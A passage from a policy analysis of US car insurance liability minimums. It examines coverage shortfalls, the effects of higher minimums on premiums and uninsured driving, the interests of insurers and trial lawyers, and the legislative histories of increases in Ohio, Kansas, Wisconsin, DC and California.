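The last column shows modelled payments rather than recorded ones. Blincoe and colleagues assumed that 55% of injured people claim on someone's liability policy and that the average limit is $254,500 per person. They got that limit by adjusting an estimate of $100,000 for 1988 for inflation, reasoning that states had not been changing their insurance rules. But limits set in dollars keep up with inflation only if drivers buy more cover or the law makes them. The assumed limit also means that a liability claimant with an average serious injury receives the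 full $201,000, far more than a driver's minimum cover would pay in most states. Motor insurance therefore probably pays a smaller share of the losses from serious injuries than the table suggests.

### Evidence that limits matter less

About 86% of the people hurt in 2019 had minor injuries, with an average loss of $5,400. Even Pennsylvania's $15,000 minimum would cover most of those losses. The Insurance Research Council's rate of 18% likewise implies that liability cover is enough in most injury claims, at least by the standard insurers apply.

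Many drivers also buy more cover than the law requires. *Is Inflation Leaving You Underinsured?* (Afilalo, 2024) reports that the average injury liability claim in 2022 was $26,501, slightly more than the $25,000 minimum common among the states. Afilalo takes this as a sign that minimum cover no longer pays for an average claim. The figure also shows that many policies are much larger than the minimum, because if every driver had only $25,000 per person, no claim could pay more than that and the average would be well below it. Businesses tend to face bigger claims. In the 2018 insurance data that Blincoe and colleagues used, the average injury claim was $13,008 for personal policies and $52,520 for commercial ones, and the worst truck crashes cost many times more.

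The typical claim is smaller than these averages, because a few very large claims pull them up.

Some claims are inflated. Vaiana, Abrahamse and Carroll (1995), in *The Costs of Excess Medical Claims for Automobile Personal Injuries*, concluded that 35–42% of the medical costs people claimed for car injuries were excess. RAND's *How Big Is the Price Tag for Excess Auto Injury Claims?* explains that the excess included staged crashes, invented injuries and exaggerated treatment for real ones. The researchers inferred the excess from the incentives that different state systems create, without checking individual claims. For example, where victims can claim for pain and suffering as well as medical bills, a larger bill can support a larger payment.

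Blincoe and colleagues' estimate was much lower, attributing 9.7% of what motor insurers paid for injuries to fraud and exaggeration. They calculated it by subtracting the legitimate losses in their model from actual payments, so the model's weaknesses affect the estimate. The two estimates also have different bases, since the earlier one is a share of medical costs claimed and this one is a share of all injury payments. Either way, inflated claims could raise the underinsured rate, which relies on the losses victims report. They are a less convincing explanation for unpaid losses among people with severe injuries, whose hospital records and disabilities are hard to fake.

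### How much do the minimums explain?

Medical costs and lost work from crash injuries came to about $135 billion in 2019. A rough estimate from the federal averages assumes that every victim had a valid claim against another driver, that every driver carried the same amount of cover per person, and that each injury was average for its severity. It also ignores the cap on each crash. On these assumptions, the cover could pay the following shares of the losses.

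| Cover per person | Share of medical and work losses it could pay |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | 22% |
| $25,000 | 27% |
| $50,000 | 37% |
| $73,000 | 41% |
| $100,000 | 45% |
| $1 million | 89% |

The $73,000 row shows Pennsylvania's 1974 minimum in 2019 prices. If the whole country had Pennsylvania's $15,000 minimum, raising it to $73,000 would increase the share of losses paid from 22% to 41%. Inflation would therefore account for about a quarter of the losses left unpaid under the $15,000 minimum. The rest would have gone unpaid even if the minimum had kept up with consumer prices, because the original amount was far below the cost of a severe injury.

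The real contribution of low minimums is smaller than a quarter, because many victims have no claim against anyone, some drivers have no insurance, and many others already hold more than the minimum. Doubling cover from $25,000 to $50,000 would pay an extra $14 billion in the hypothetical case. If only 55% of victims could claim, as the federal model assumes, and half of the drivers they claimed against already had $50,000 of cover, the gain would be about $4 billion, or roughly 1% of the $340 billion. Counting pain and suffering would make the gain larger, since more claims would then exceed the limit.

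So low minimums explain only a small part of the national shortfall, and the 54% figure is weak evidence for raising them. Low minimums matter much more to the minority of victims who are seriously injured by a driver with minimum cover. The average serious injury costs $201,000, of which a $15,000 policy pays about 7% and a $73,000 policy would pay about 36%.

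## Do higher minimums raise premiums or create more uninsured drivers?

Opponents of higher minimums usually object that premiums will rise and that some drivers will respond by dropping their insurance. Premiums do rise for drivers who buy only the minimum, because they have to buy more cover, so the important question is by how much. Studies have found no clear rise in uninsured driving after minimums increase, but most of them could not have detected a small rise.

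### Why twice the cover costs less than twice as much

An insurer pays some or all of the first $15,000 of cover on every injury claim. It pays the next $15,000 only on claims above $15,000, so the second $15,000 of cover costs less than the first. Suppose ten out of 1,000 drivers injure someone in a given year. Seven of the injuries cost $5,000, two cost $20,000 and one costs $200,000.

| Limit per person | Insurer pays in total | Cost per driver | Cost of each $1,000 of cover in the top layer |
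|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $80,000 | $80 | $5.33 |
| $30,000 | $105,000 | $105 | $1.67 |
| $100,000 | $175,000 | $175 | $1.00 |

Doubling the limit from $15,000 to $30,000 raises the cost of injury claims by 31%. The premium would rise by less than 31%, because part of it covers expenses, such as billing, that are about the same at any limit.

Actual quotes show the same pattern. Wachtel was shopping for car insurance in Harrisburg while working on the Pennsylvania study, and she and Robinette published the monthly premiums she was quoted in January 2020. She was 33, with good credit and one accident in the previous five years.

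| Insurer | 15/30/5 | Next level | 100/300/100 | Rise from minimum to next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | $55 | $65 | $76 | 18% |
| Geico | $122 | $127 | $130 | 4% |
| Allstate | $136 | $141 | No clear quote | 4% |
| MetLife | $182 | $191 | $204 | 5% |
| State Farm | $193 | $204 | $231 | 6% |
| National General | $196 | $203 | $209 | 4% |

The next level, 25/50/25 at most of these insurers, cost $5 to $11 a month more than the minimum. The choice of insurer affected the price far more than the choice of limit. Erie, which did not sell the minimum, quoted $102 for 25/50/25, less than five of the six others charged for 15/30/5.

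Robinette and Wachtel acknowledge that one driver's quotes can't establish an average. The percentage rise was also largest at the cheapest insurer, where someone short of money would probably buy. Wachtel leased her car, and leasing companies usually require collision cover. If her quotes included it, the percentage rise would be larger for someone buying only liability cover.

### Average premiums after an increase

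Robinette and Wachtel also looked at average premiums in five states that had raised their minimums. They compared the year of each increase with the year after. Some of the effect may already have appeared in the year of the increase, so the last two columns below use their figures to compare the year before the increase with the year after.

| State and year of increase | State, following year | Nation, following year | State, over two years | Nation, over two years |
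|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, 2010 | +0.2% | +0.7% | −0.8% | +1.0% |
| Maryland, 2011 | +1.1% | +2.2% | +2.0% | +2.9% |
| Texas, 2011 | −2.2% | +2.2% | −2.9% | +2.9% |
| Ohio, 2013 | +3.5% | +3.2% | +7.5% | +6.7% |
| Illinois, 2015 | +4.1% | +5.3% | +7.9% | +8.0% |

On either measure, only Ohio's premiums rose faster than the national average, and only slightly. Over two years, premiums in Illinois rose at almost exactly the national rate. The American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, made a similar comparison with data for 2008 to 2022. Its *Raising Auto Insurance Minimums December 2024 Update* (2024) reported that premiums in states that raised their minimums grew more slowly than the national average over both one and five years.

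These comparisons rule out a large jump in the average premium, but they are weak evidence about the drivers who have to buy more cover. Robinette and Wachtel cite an estimate from about 2010 that 12% of Pennsylvania's motorists bought the minimum. If those drivers paid $500 a year and their premiums rose by 20%, the average across all drivers would rise by only $12, or 1.5% of an $800 average. The two-year gaps between state and national growth in the table range from almost six points below to nearly one point above, so a rise of that size would be impossible to detect.

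The average used by the American Association for Justice also includes collision and comprehensive cover, which pay for damage to the policyholder's own car. Many drivers who buy only the minimum do without them. And the national average is not a proper control group, because legislators may find it easier to raise a minimum when premiums in their state are already steady. Slow premium growth afterwards would then not show that the increase had little effect on premiums.

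Figures for liability premiums alone would be better evidence. *Impact of rate regulation on the personal auto insurance market* (Brinkmann, Watkins and Webb, 2024) found that average liability premiums in Illinois rose by 5% between 2016 and 2020, half the national rate. But that period starts after Illinois raised its minimums in 2015, so it misses any initial jump in premiums.

### California's 2025 increase

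California's increase should be a better test because it was much larger than most, but insurers' rate filings are of limited help in measuring its effect on premiums. Lara, the insurance commissioner, told insurers to submit the new limits as a "rule filing without rate impact". An insurer calculates a premium by multiplying a base rate by a series of factors, one of which depends on the limit. The filing added a factor for 30/60/15, if the insurer didn't already have one, and changed nothing else. Rates therefore officially stayed the same, but a driver who moved from the factor for 15/30/5 to the higher one for 30/60/15 still paid more.

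State Farm told customers in *Understanding California's new auto liability coverage law* (2024) that policies with lower limits would automatically renew at the new minimum from January 2025, and that this could affect their premiums. Jerry, an online insurance seller, reported in *California Car Insurance Minimums to Rise in 2025* (2024) that insurers expected increases of 20% to 50%. This forecast deserves little weight because it is second-hand and Jerry benefits when drivers shop around.

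The average cost of full coverage in California fell by $208, to $2,333 a year, according to Insurify's *California Car Insurance Rates Plunged by 8% in 2025, New Report Finds* (2026). But full coverage includes damage to the driver's own car, and many people who buy it already had liability limits above the old minimum.

Kemper, an insurer that specialises in drivers with few other options, is more informative. Its chief executive told investors that most of its customers buy minimum limits and about half buy only liability cover (MarketBeat, 2025). A year later, *Kemper Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (MarketBeat, 2026) linked the company's higher California losses to the new minimums, which had brought more lawyers into claims and made claims larger. Kemper had raised its rates by 6.9% on about two-thirds of the business.

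This matters because the worked example above assumes that claims stay the same when the limit rises. A lawyer who takes a third of the recovery can earn at most $5,000 from a claim against a $15,000 policy, but up to $10,000 from one against a $30,000 policy. The higher limit makes more claims worth a lawyer's time, so the second layer of cover costs more than past claims would suggest. Some of the extra money goes to people whose losses previously went unpaid, and some may go to inflated claims. Kemper's management had a reason to blame outside events for a disappointing quarter, and the rate rise may partly reflect other costs. Even so, the rate rise is the closest thing to direct evidence about drivers who buy minimum cover, and it suggests that they paid noticeably more.

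### Uninsured drivers after an increase

Robinette and Wachtel compared uninsured rates in seven states that raised their minimums. The table gives each state's 2009 rate and the changes, in percentage points, calculated from their figures. The last column is rounded because the state rates for 2007 are whole numbers.

| State and year of increase | Uninsured in 2009 | Change, 2009 to 2012 | Change, 2012 to 2015 | Change, 2007 to 2015 |
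|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, 2009 | 21.8% | −2.2 | −1.2 | −8 |
| Oregon, 2009 | 10.4% | −1.4 | +3.7 | +2 |
| Utah, 2009 | 8.2% | −2.4 | +2.4 | 0 |
| Louisiana, 2010 | 12.9% | +1.0 | −0.9 | +1 |
| Maryland, 2011 | 14.9% | −2.7 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Texas, 2011 | 14.9% | −1.6 | +0.8 | −1 |
| Ohio, 2013 | 15.7% | −2.2 | −1.1 | −4 |
| United States | 13.8% | −1.2 | +0.4 | Not given |

The comparison covers 2012 to 2015 for Ohio and 2009 to 2012 for the other six states. Over those periods, the uninsured rate fell in six of the seven states, all but Louisiana, and each of those six did better than the country as a whole.

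The result depends on the years chosen. For the three states that raised their minimums in 2009, the "before" figure comes from that same year. By 2015 the uninsured rate had gone back up in Oregon, Utah, Texas and Maryland, and Oregon's was well above its starting level. Between 2007 and 2015, the rate fell in Alabama, Ohio and Texas, hardly changed in Utah and Maryland, and rose in Oregon and Louisiana. Oregon had raised only its property minimum and Utah only its total per crash, so neither provides much evidence about the effect of raising the minimum per injured person. The economy was also recovering from a deep recession after 2009, which would have helped people keep up their insurance payments whatever the minimum was.

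Differences in uninsured rates between states are also hard to attribute to their minimums. In 2015 Florida had the lowest minimums and the highest uninsured rate, 26.7%, while Maine had the highest minimums and the lowest rate, 4.5%. But Alaska had the same minimums as Maine and an uninsured rate of 15.4%.

In *Uninsured and Underinsured Motorists*, a report for Arizona's transport department, Markkula (2004) found that states with higher minimums had lower uninsured rates from 1995 to 1997. The average rate was 17.5% in states that required 10/20 for injuries, 16.6% at 15/30, 13.2% at 20/40 and 12.0% at 25/50. These figures don't establish that higher minimums persuade people to buy insurance, because Markkula also found that states with higher minimums had smaller minority populations, and that uninsured rates were higher where minority populations were larger. The report also cites evidence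 that some insurers turned away drivers from minority neighbourhoods more often, even though minority drivers had no more accidents than others.

The most careful study is *Factors Associated with Differences in the Incidence of Uninsured Motorists* (Borba, 2019), which the actuarial firm Milliman produced for the insurers' own research council using data for all 50 states from 2009 to 2015. Borba expected higher minimums to raise premiums and therefore the number of uninsured drivers. On simple averages, however, states with higher minimums had fewer uninsured drivers, with 13.2% uninsured in states with low minimums, 12.4% in the middle group and 9.9% in states with high ones. Once regressions accounted for income, education, unemployment and other state laws, minimum limits had no statistically significant relationship with the uninsured rate, and Borba dropped them from the final models.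 The uninsured rate was related to unemployment, and a requirement that drivers buy cover against uninsured motorists was associated with a rate about 3.5 percentage points lower.

The American Association for Justice cites this study to support its claim that higher minimums go with fewer uninsured drivers. The raw averages show that pattern, but the regressions support only the weaker claim that minimums made no detectable difference. Few states changed their minimums during those seven years, so Borba mainly compared states with one another and could not show what happens when a state raises its minimums.

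Price keeps some people from buying insurance. Markkula reports that several studies found more uninsured drivers where insurance cost more. The report also describes a 1997 California survey in which about 30% of owners of uninsured vehicles said the main reason was cost, and 49% said the vehicle did not run or they did not use it. Only about a hundred people in the survey had an uninsured vehicle, so the percentages are rough.

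There is no answer yet for the states that raised their minimums in 2025, because the latest estimates, in the Insurance Research Council's *Uninsured and Underinsured Motorists*, stop at 2023. Later figures will be harder to interpret because uninsured driving jumped in 2020, and a state's rate could fall simply as the effects of the pandemic wear off.

### What a better study would compare

A better study would follow individual policies instead of state averages. California's change suits this because drivers moved to the new limits at renewal, and so at different times during 2025. Researchers could compare drivers who held the old minimum with drivers at the same insurer who already had 30/60/15 or more. They would record each driver's premium before and after renewal, and whether the driver let the policy lapse without buying another. Many states already match insurance policies against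 vehicle registrations, which would show whether a driver who left had changed insurers.

Suppose the lapse rate among minimum buyers rose from 10% to 13%, while the rate among the other drivers rose from 5% to 6%. The higher minimum would then account for about two percentage points of the rise among minimum buyers, since their rate would probably have risen by one point anyway. Repeating the comparison in a neighbouring state that had not changed its law would help rule out other causes, such as a downturn that hit poorer drivers hardest.

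Statewide uninsured rates are too imprecise to show whether a higher minimum leads some drivers to drop insurance. If 12% of drivers hold the minimum and one in twenty of them drops insurance, the uninsured rate rises by 0.6 percentage points. The Insurance Research Council has revised its past estimates of that rate by more than 0.6 points.

### Who pays and who benefits

Each group that argues about minimums has something at stake. Trial lawyers usually take a share of what their clients recover, so higher limits mean higher fees for members of the American Association for Justice. In December 2024 the association said that raising minimums "does not increase drivers' premiums". By January 2026 it said only that premiums do not rise "disproportionately", which is easier to defend. It also argues that insurers can afford higher minimums because property and casualty insurers made $167 billion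 in 2024. That total includes home and business insurance, and even a very profitable insurer will normally charge more for a policy if it expects to pay more in claims.

The Consumer Federation of America (2024), which campaigns on insurance costs for low-income drivers, opposed a bill to double the District of Columbia's injury minimums to $50,000 and $100,000. It predicted "dramatic rate increases" and more uninsured drivers. Wachtel's insurance quotes make the prediction about rates look too strong, but they were for a driver with good credit, and the Federation is concerned with low-income drivers. By focusing on premiums, it gives less weight to the people those drivers injure.

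Insurers have mixed interests in raising limits because they collect more premium but also pay larger claims, and lawmakers may try to control the price of anything they force people to buy. Markkula gives similar reasons why compulsory insurance may not make insurers more profitable. Insurers' traditional argument against compulsory insurance was that it did not reduce the number of uninsured drivers.

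Robinette and Wachtel argue that poorer drivers stand to gain the most from higher minimums, because they are as likely to be injured by another driver as to injure someone and are the least likely to have savings or other insurance. This is a good argument about poorer people as victims, but extra liability cover does almost nothing for a judgment-proof driver who has to buy it. Such drivers benefit only if they are hit by someone who has also been made to buy more cover. Those who never have a serious crash pay the higher premium and get nothing back.

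Victims as a group would almost certainly receive more money. In the example of 1,000 drivers, raising the limit from $15,000 to $30,000 increases total payments from $80,000 to $105,000. About 24% of the drivers would have to drop their insurance before payments fell below $80,000, assuming those who dropped it were no more dangerous than the rest. The increase doesn't help people with $5,000 injuries, because the old limit already covered them in full. They would lose that payment if the driver who hit them had dropped insurance.

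### California's low-cost policy

California deals with this problem by letting some poorer drivers carry less cover. Its Low Cost Auto programme, created in 1999, sells policies with limits of 10/20/3. To qualify, drivers must have a low income, a car worth no more than $25,000 and either a good driving record or a new licence. The programme's limits did not change when the standard minimum rose in 2025, according to the California Department of Insurance's *California's Low Cost Auto Insurance* (2024).

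Few people used California's low-cost insurance programme at first. Markkula found only 2,503 active policies in the early 2000s, equal to about 0.2% of the number of adults living in poverty in Los Angeles and San Francisco counties, the only two it then covered. A policy cost $314 to $347 a year. The California Department of Insurance's *2025 Report to the Legislature & Consumer Education and Outreach Plan* (2025) records 46,175 active policies by 2024 and a rise in applications from 21,157 to 34,171 in a year. Much of the growth came before the new minimums took effect, so the general rise in premiums and better publicity probably explain more of it than the minimums do. The programme is still tiny for a state that had 28 million private vehicles in 2001.

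A low-cost policy is better for victims than no policy, and it largely answers the objection that higher minimums price poor drivers out. But somebody injured by a driver in the programme can collect at most $10,000 from the policy, a third of the standard minimum. A subsidy toward the standard premium would keep these drivers insured without cutting what their victims receive, though taxpayers would have to fund it. The programme's limits are also fixed in dollars. They were already 10/20/3 when Markkula described them in 2004, and inflation has reduced their value since.

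## Why do legislatures leave the amounts alone?

A liability minimum written in dollars loses value unless the legislature raises it, and stopping a bill takes far less effort than passing one. In Ohio, Kansas and the District of Columbia, bills to raise the minimums repeatedly died without a final vote. Sometimes legislators openly decide that higher minimums cost too much. In 2011, Wisconsin legislators voted to undo an increase that was barely a year old.

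### Policy drift

The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses the term "policy drift" for what happens when a law's effects change because circumstances change but its text does not. He developed the idea from American social policy, and stressed that drift is often more than an oversight. People who dislike a policy but lack the votes to repeal it can get much the same result by blocking updates, without anyone having to vote for a cut. A bill to raise a state's minimums usually needs approval from a committee and the full chamber in each house, and then from the governor, so opponents can stop it by winning at any one of these stages.

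Indexation, the automatic adjustment of a legal amount by a published measure such as consumer prices, would reverse this advantage. Kent Weaver, another political scientist, argued in *Automatic Government* (1988) that politicians adopt it partly to avoid blame for unpopular decisions. Indexation should therefore appeal to legislators here, because the minimum would rise without anyone voting for higher premiums. But opponents can foresee all the future increases when the bill is first debated. Glassic, who runs the District of Columbia's insurance trade group, objected that automatic increases would mean "locking in higher costs without future legislative debate".

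Legislatures can keep minimums ahead of inflation, as Kansas did from 1957 to 1981. The Kansas House Committee on Insurance's *Report of the Subcommittee on HB 2104* (2018) gives the state's minimums as 5/10/1 in 1957, 15/30/5 in 1973 and 25/50/10 in 1981. The first figure, the amount for one victim, grew fivefold over those years, while consumer prices roughly tripled. Then the legislature stopped raising the injury minimums, and by the end of 2017 the $25,000 had 38% of its 1981 buying power.

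High inflation may have helped keep legislators' attention on the amounts before then. Many of the old amounts in other states also date from between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, when prices were rising quickly or states were rewriting their motor insurance laws anyway. Inflation of 2% or 3% a year eventually erodes the amounts just as much, but it gives nobody a particular reason to act in any given year.

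### Who would notice an increase?

The cost of a higher minimum is easier to see than the benefit. In the earlier example of 1,000 drivers, raising the limit from $15,000 to $30,000 adds $25 a year to the cost of insuring each driver, and three injured people share the extra $25,000. Drivers see the increase on their next bill. The three victims can't campaign for the higher limit, because they don't yet know they will be hurt.

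However, most drivers would pay nothing extra if the minimum rose, since they already hold more than the minimum. Hodge (2018), in *2104 Increasing the Bodily Limits and Altering the Offset Provisions*, estimated that 13% of Kansas drivers had minimum cover and that doubling their injury cover would cost them $30 to $50 a year. Hodge was the state representative behind the Kansas bill, so he had a reason to choose low figures. Some of the other 87% might save money. Gerald Stebelton, who sponsored a similar bill in Ohio, made this argument in the Dayton Daily News' *Insurers resisting efforts to raise auto liability minimums* (2010), saying that drivers with better policies already pay for low minimums through the price of their underinsured motorist cover.

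So the visibility of premiums can't be the whole explanation, because legislators who followed most drivers' financial interests would have little reason to leave the minimums alone. Probably few voters know their state's minimum, and organised groups shape the decision instead. Private motorists, unlike truckers, have no strong lobby on this issue, so insurers often speak for them.

### Why would insurers oppose selling more insurance?

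Insurers opposed higher minimums in all the states described below, even though higher minimums oblige people to buy more insurance. They most often argue that some drivers would drop their cover. Ohio's insurers added that the "overwhelming majority" of drivers already bought more than the minimum, and that the increase would fall mainly on young people living paycheck to paycheck. In West Virginia, according to Insurance Journal, the head of the insurers' federation said higher minimums were unnecessary because the average claim was only $14,000 for injuries and $2,900 for property. That argument is weak because minor injuries pull the average down, and the minimum matters most to people with serious injuries.

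The benefit to insurers from the Kansas bill is small and uncertain. A commentary in a sponsored series in Insurance Journal nonetheless treated the industry's opposition as evidence that the bill was a bad idea, since insurers "otherwise would benefit from selling more coverage". On Hodge's figures, the extra premium averages between $4 and $6.50 a year across all Kansas drivers, while an insurer loses the whole premium of any customer who leaves. Claims may also grow by more than the insurer expected, as Kemper's apparently did in California, and where a regulator must approve rates, the insurer may have to wait before charging more.

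Bills to raise minimums also tend to contain other changes that insurers like even less. The Kansas bill would have ended a rule called the offset, which reduces a victim's own underinsured motorist cover by whatever the other driver's insurer pays. If a victim with $50,000 of this cover is badly hurt by a driver with $25,000 of liability cover, the two policies together pay $50,000 under the offset, but could pay $75,000 without it.

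Insurance agents usually earn commission on premiums and do not pay claims, so they should support higher minimums if selling more cover is their main consideration. Agents in Ohio did support them, and agents in Kansas spoke in favour of that state's bill. The head of Ohio's independent agents' association called the state's minimums "just so woefully low", and estimated that doubling them would cost a man in his early twenties with a speeding ticket about $6 a month. The exception was Jim Buchanan, a West Virginia agent with 5,300 customers, almost all of whom bought the minimum. He said that many of them dropped their insurance around Christmas, when money was tight, and that customers had called to complain about a rise of one dollar. Evidence from three states is limited, but it suggests that insurers' worries about paying larger claims and losing their poorest customers outweigh the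 appeal of extra sales.

### Trial lawyers and consumer groups

Trial lawyers are the main organised supporters of higher minimums. Their associations backed increases in Kansas, West Virginia, Wisconsin, California and the District of Columbia, and Stebelton was a trial lawyer. In *HB 2104*, Denton (2017) stated the Kansas association's support for the bill, and the association later paid consultants to analyse the bill's cost. Victims have few other allies with money to spend. But higher limits also mean higher legal fees, so opponents can easily dismiss a bill as a favour to lawyers.

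Hospitals and health insurers pay some of the bills that liability insurance does not, so they have some reason to support higher minimums. The Kansas subcommittee asked both for data, but the committee's summary of who spoke for the bill lists only private citizens, injury lawyers and insurance agents. Hospitals may have too little at stake, since their unpaid care is a very small part of crash costs.

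Consumer groups disagree about raising the minimums. In the District of Columbia, the Consumer Federation of America argued that the Council should make car insurance cheaper before requiring more of it. It cited the District's finding that Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 and white drivers $705. It also reported that drivers with poor credit paid $1,306 and those with excellent credit $557. The Federation wanted a ban on pricing by credit score, job or education, and a low-cost policy, modelled on California's, for poorer drivers.

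Robert Herrell, head of the Consumer Federation of California, took the other side in Capitol Weekly's *Car crash victims get hurt in their pocketbook, too* (2022). He described a girl who lost both parents to a negligent driver and received $30,000, the most the policy would pay for the two deaths. He put the cost of higher minimums at the price of one coffee a month. Both groups claim to speak for people on low incomes, but Herrell's is mainly concerned with those who get hurt, while the other focuses on drivers who have to buy the policy.

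### Bills that died in committee

Jon Husted, a Republican, introduced a bill to raise Ohio's minimums when he joined the legislature in 2001. He joked that lawmakers had last updated them around the time he was born. That bill and several later ones failed. Stebelton, also a Republican, tried again in February 2009 with a bill to double all three amounts. Seventeen months later, the House insurance committee, which had a Democratic chairman, had not held a hearing on it. Stebelton believed that the chairman did not want the bill to leave the committee and that the full House would have passed it. The minimums rose in December 2013, twelve years after Husted's first attempt.

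Party politics does not explain this delay very well, since Republicans were proposing the increase and a Democrat was holding it up. Hacker's idea about blocked updates fits better, because nobody had to defend $12,500 as the right amount for an injured person. Even Husted, who still supported an increase in 2010, suggested waiting for the economy to recover.

Kansas gave the question more attention, but the result was much the same. In February 2015 a House committee held a hearing on higher minimums, took no action and called for a study, according to the Kansas Legislature (2015). That study led to a 2016 law that raised the property minimum from $10,000 to $25,000 but left the injury minimums alone. HB 2104 then proposed to double the injury minimums to 50/100. The committee held hearings in 2017 and asked for another study. The study committee asked for better data, and in January 2018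 a three-member subcommittee sent out a list of questions.

Legislative staff could not find out how many Kansans held minimum cover, because the state's annual survey of insurers asked only about much larger policies. They found that the 1981 injury minimum would have been about $65,600 if it had followed consumer prices and $143,300 if it had followed medical prices. They also listed eleven increases in other states, and the uninsured rate had fallen after seven of them. The subcommittee met twice and recommended against the bill without giving reasons. Hodge accepted that "the industry has spoken" on the offset and proposed separating the minimums from it, but Kansas Legislature's *HB 2104* (2017) died in committee that May.

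Property minimums may be easier to raise than injury minimums because much of the money paid on property claims moves between insurers. When a collision insurer pays to repair its customer's car, it can reclaim the cost from the at-fault driver's insurer, up to that driver's limit. A higher property minimum therefore costs one insurer more but lets another recover more. Less of the cost of injury claims is offset this way, and those claims also bring in lawyers. This would help explain why Oregon also raised only its property minimum, and why several other states raised their property minimums by a larger proportion than their injury minimums.

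West Virginia reached a compromise in 2013. Its minimums, set in 1979, were $40,000 for all injuries in a crash and $10,000 for property. A Senate bill would have raised them to $100,000 and $25,000. After insurers warned of higher premiums and more uninsured drivers, the banking and insurance committee kept the new property figure but cut the injury figure to $50,000. Consumer prices had more than tripled since 1979, so raising the injury minimum by a quarter restored very little of its value. Yet insurers estimated the cost at only $2 to $5 a month, and the state insurance commissioner was reluctant to predict whether more people would go uninsured. The state now requires the committee's amounts, along with $25,000 for injuries to any one person.

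### Wisconsin's increase and reversal

In 2009 Wisconsin's Democrats used the state budget to make car insurance compulsory and double the injury minimums, from 25/50 to 50/100. Governor Jim Doyle vetoed two further increases the legislature had planned for later years, but kept a plan to review the amounts against consumer prices every five years from 2017, according to Axley's *Changes to Wisconsin Auto Insurance* (2009). The new minimums took effect in January 2010 and matched those of Alaska and Maine, the highest in the country.

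Republicans won control of the state government that November and by January had introduced bills to reverse the changes. Insurance Journal reported that, at a joint hearing of the two insurance committees, they argued that the public had no chance to comment on requirements passed in a budget, and that higher premiums were forcing people to go without insurance. Democrats replied that nobody had produced hard evidence linking the minimums to higher premiums.

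The insurers' association testified that coverage at the new limits could cost up to 42% more and said reversing them would give consumers a choice, according to Insurance Journal. Wisconsin's trial lawyers said the reversal would let drunk drivers carry less insurance. Hamilton Consulting noted that some Democrats also supported the reversal. Governor Scott Walker signed it into law in April 2011, fifteen months after the higher minimums began.

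| | 2009 law | 2011 law |
|---|---|---|
| Liability minimum | 50/100/15 | 25/50/10 |
| Insurance compulsory | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest underinsured motorist cover on sale | 100/300 | 50/100 |
| Adjustment for inflation | Every five years from 2017 | None |

The Wisconsin Legislative Council's *2011 Wisconsin Act 14* describes the second law as largely a return to the old rules. The law restored the dollar amounts from the 1980s, which inflation had since made less valuable, and removed the inflation adjustment six years before the first one was due. Indexation can keep a minimum from losing value when legislators neglect it, but a later legislature can still repeal the indexation.

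The best evidence that legislators were responding to a real increase in cost comes from Wisconsin. Glassic reports that liability premiums there rose 9.9% in 2010, compared with 1.9% nationally, then fell 2.7% in 2012 while the national average rose 2.3%. Premiums rose and fell with the law, which is more persuasive than an increase alone would be. Compulsory insurance can't explain the fall, because it remained in force after 2011.

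Besides changing the liability minimum, the 2009 law required larger underinsured motorist policies and, according to the trial lawyers, let families who insured several cars collect on more than one policy. The 2011 law reversed all of these changes, so average premiums can't show how much the liability minimum alone affected them. There was no comparable jump in premiums in the five states discussed earlier, which changed their minimums by smaller amounts.

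The timing also favoured repeal. By the time of the hearing, drivers had been paying the new premiums for a year, but serious injury claims take years to settle. Few of the people who stood to gain from the higher limits would have received any money, and many had not yet been hurt. Passing the increase in a budget may also have made repeal more likely. It avoided the committee stage where Ohio's bills had died, but it left insurers and Republicans with no stake in keeping the increase.

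### The District of Columbia

The District had required $25,000 per person since 1986. Phil Mendelson, the chairman of its Council, introduced bills to raise the minimums in 2021 and 2025, and similar bills came before the Council in 2019 and 2024. The 2019 bill had a public hearing but went no further, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2019).

Even the insurers conceded part of the argument at a hearing in December 2024. *One Year Later, Crash Victims Still Wait for Common-Sense Reform* (Musso, 2025), a column by the head of the local trial lawyers' association, quotes Glassic as telling the Council that "things need to change". Glassic still opposed the next bill, which proposed a minimum of 50/100 for injuries. He wrote that nearly a third of the District's drivers held less than this. Hodge's figure for Kansas was only 13%, so the affordability objection is stronger in the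 District.

The bill's history in FastDemocracy's *Motor Vehicle Insurance Modernization Act of 2025* (2025) suggests that a bill's progress depends heavily on who controls its committee. The bill spent a year with the business committee. In January 2026 the Council moved it to the Committee of the Whole, which Mendelson chairs, and it passed its final reading within five months. The Council may have moved it for unrelated reasons. The mayor let it become law without signing it, and it took effect in August 2026, forty years after the last major reform.

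Automatic increases can slow a minimum's loss of value without keeping up with costs. The D.C. Council's *Motor Vehicle Insurance Modernization Amendment Act of 2024* (2024), as introduced, would have added $5,000 every five years from 2028. The Consumer Federation of America described this adjustment as a link to consumer prices, but the amount was fixed. On a $50,000 minimum, the first increase is worth about 1.9% a year, and each later one would be a smaller percentage.

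### How California passed SB 1107

California's legislature raised its 1967 minimums in 2022, after a new bargain between trial lawyers and insurers. Party control alone does not explain the timing, because Democrats had already controlled both houses for more than twenty years.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, the state's trial lawyers' association, sponsored SB 1107. In Advocate's *Insurance reform is CAOC legislative priority for 2022*, the association at first reported "stiff opposition" from insurers. It commissioned a former insurance commissioner to show that premiums would rise very little. Lara, the commissioner at the time, supported the bill. The association then negotiated with the Personal Insurance Federation of California, and the bill's terms changed.

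| | Old minimum | Bill in April 2022 | From 2025 | From 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's injuries | $15,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| All injuries in a crash | $30,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Property | $5,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |

Insurers got a smaller initial increase in the property minimum and, probably more valuable to them, new rules on settlement demands. An insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle can owe more than the policy limit, so a lawyer can send a demand with a short deadline and hope the insurer misses it. Peverini and Tratten (2022), writing for the trial lawyers, explain that the lawyers agreed to keep such demands open for at least 30 days, or 33 if sent by post. Demands would also have to be clearly labelled and include basic details such as the date of the crash. These rules went into a separate bill, SB 1155. According to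 BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1107* (2022), SB 1107 would take effect only if SB 1155 also became law, so neither side could take its half of the deal without the other.

The Assembly passed SB 1107 by 60 votes to 1 and the Senate agreed to the final version by 31 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1107* (2022). One of its eight sponsors was a Republican. In Wisconsin, by contrast, one party passed an increase and the other removed it.

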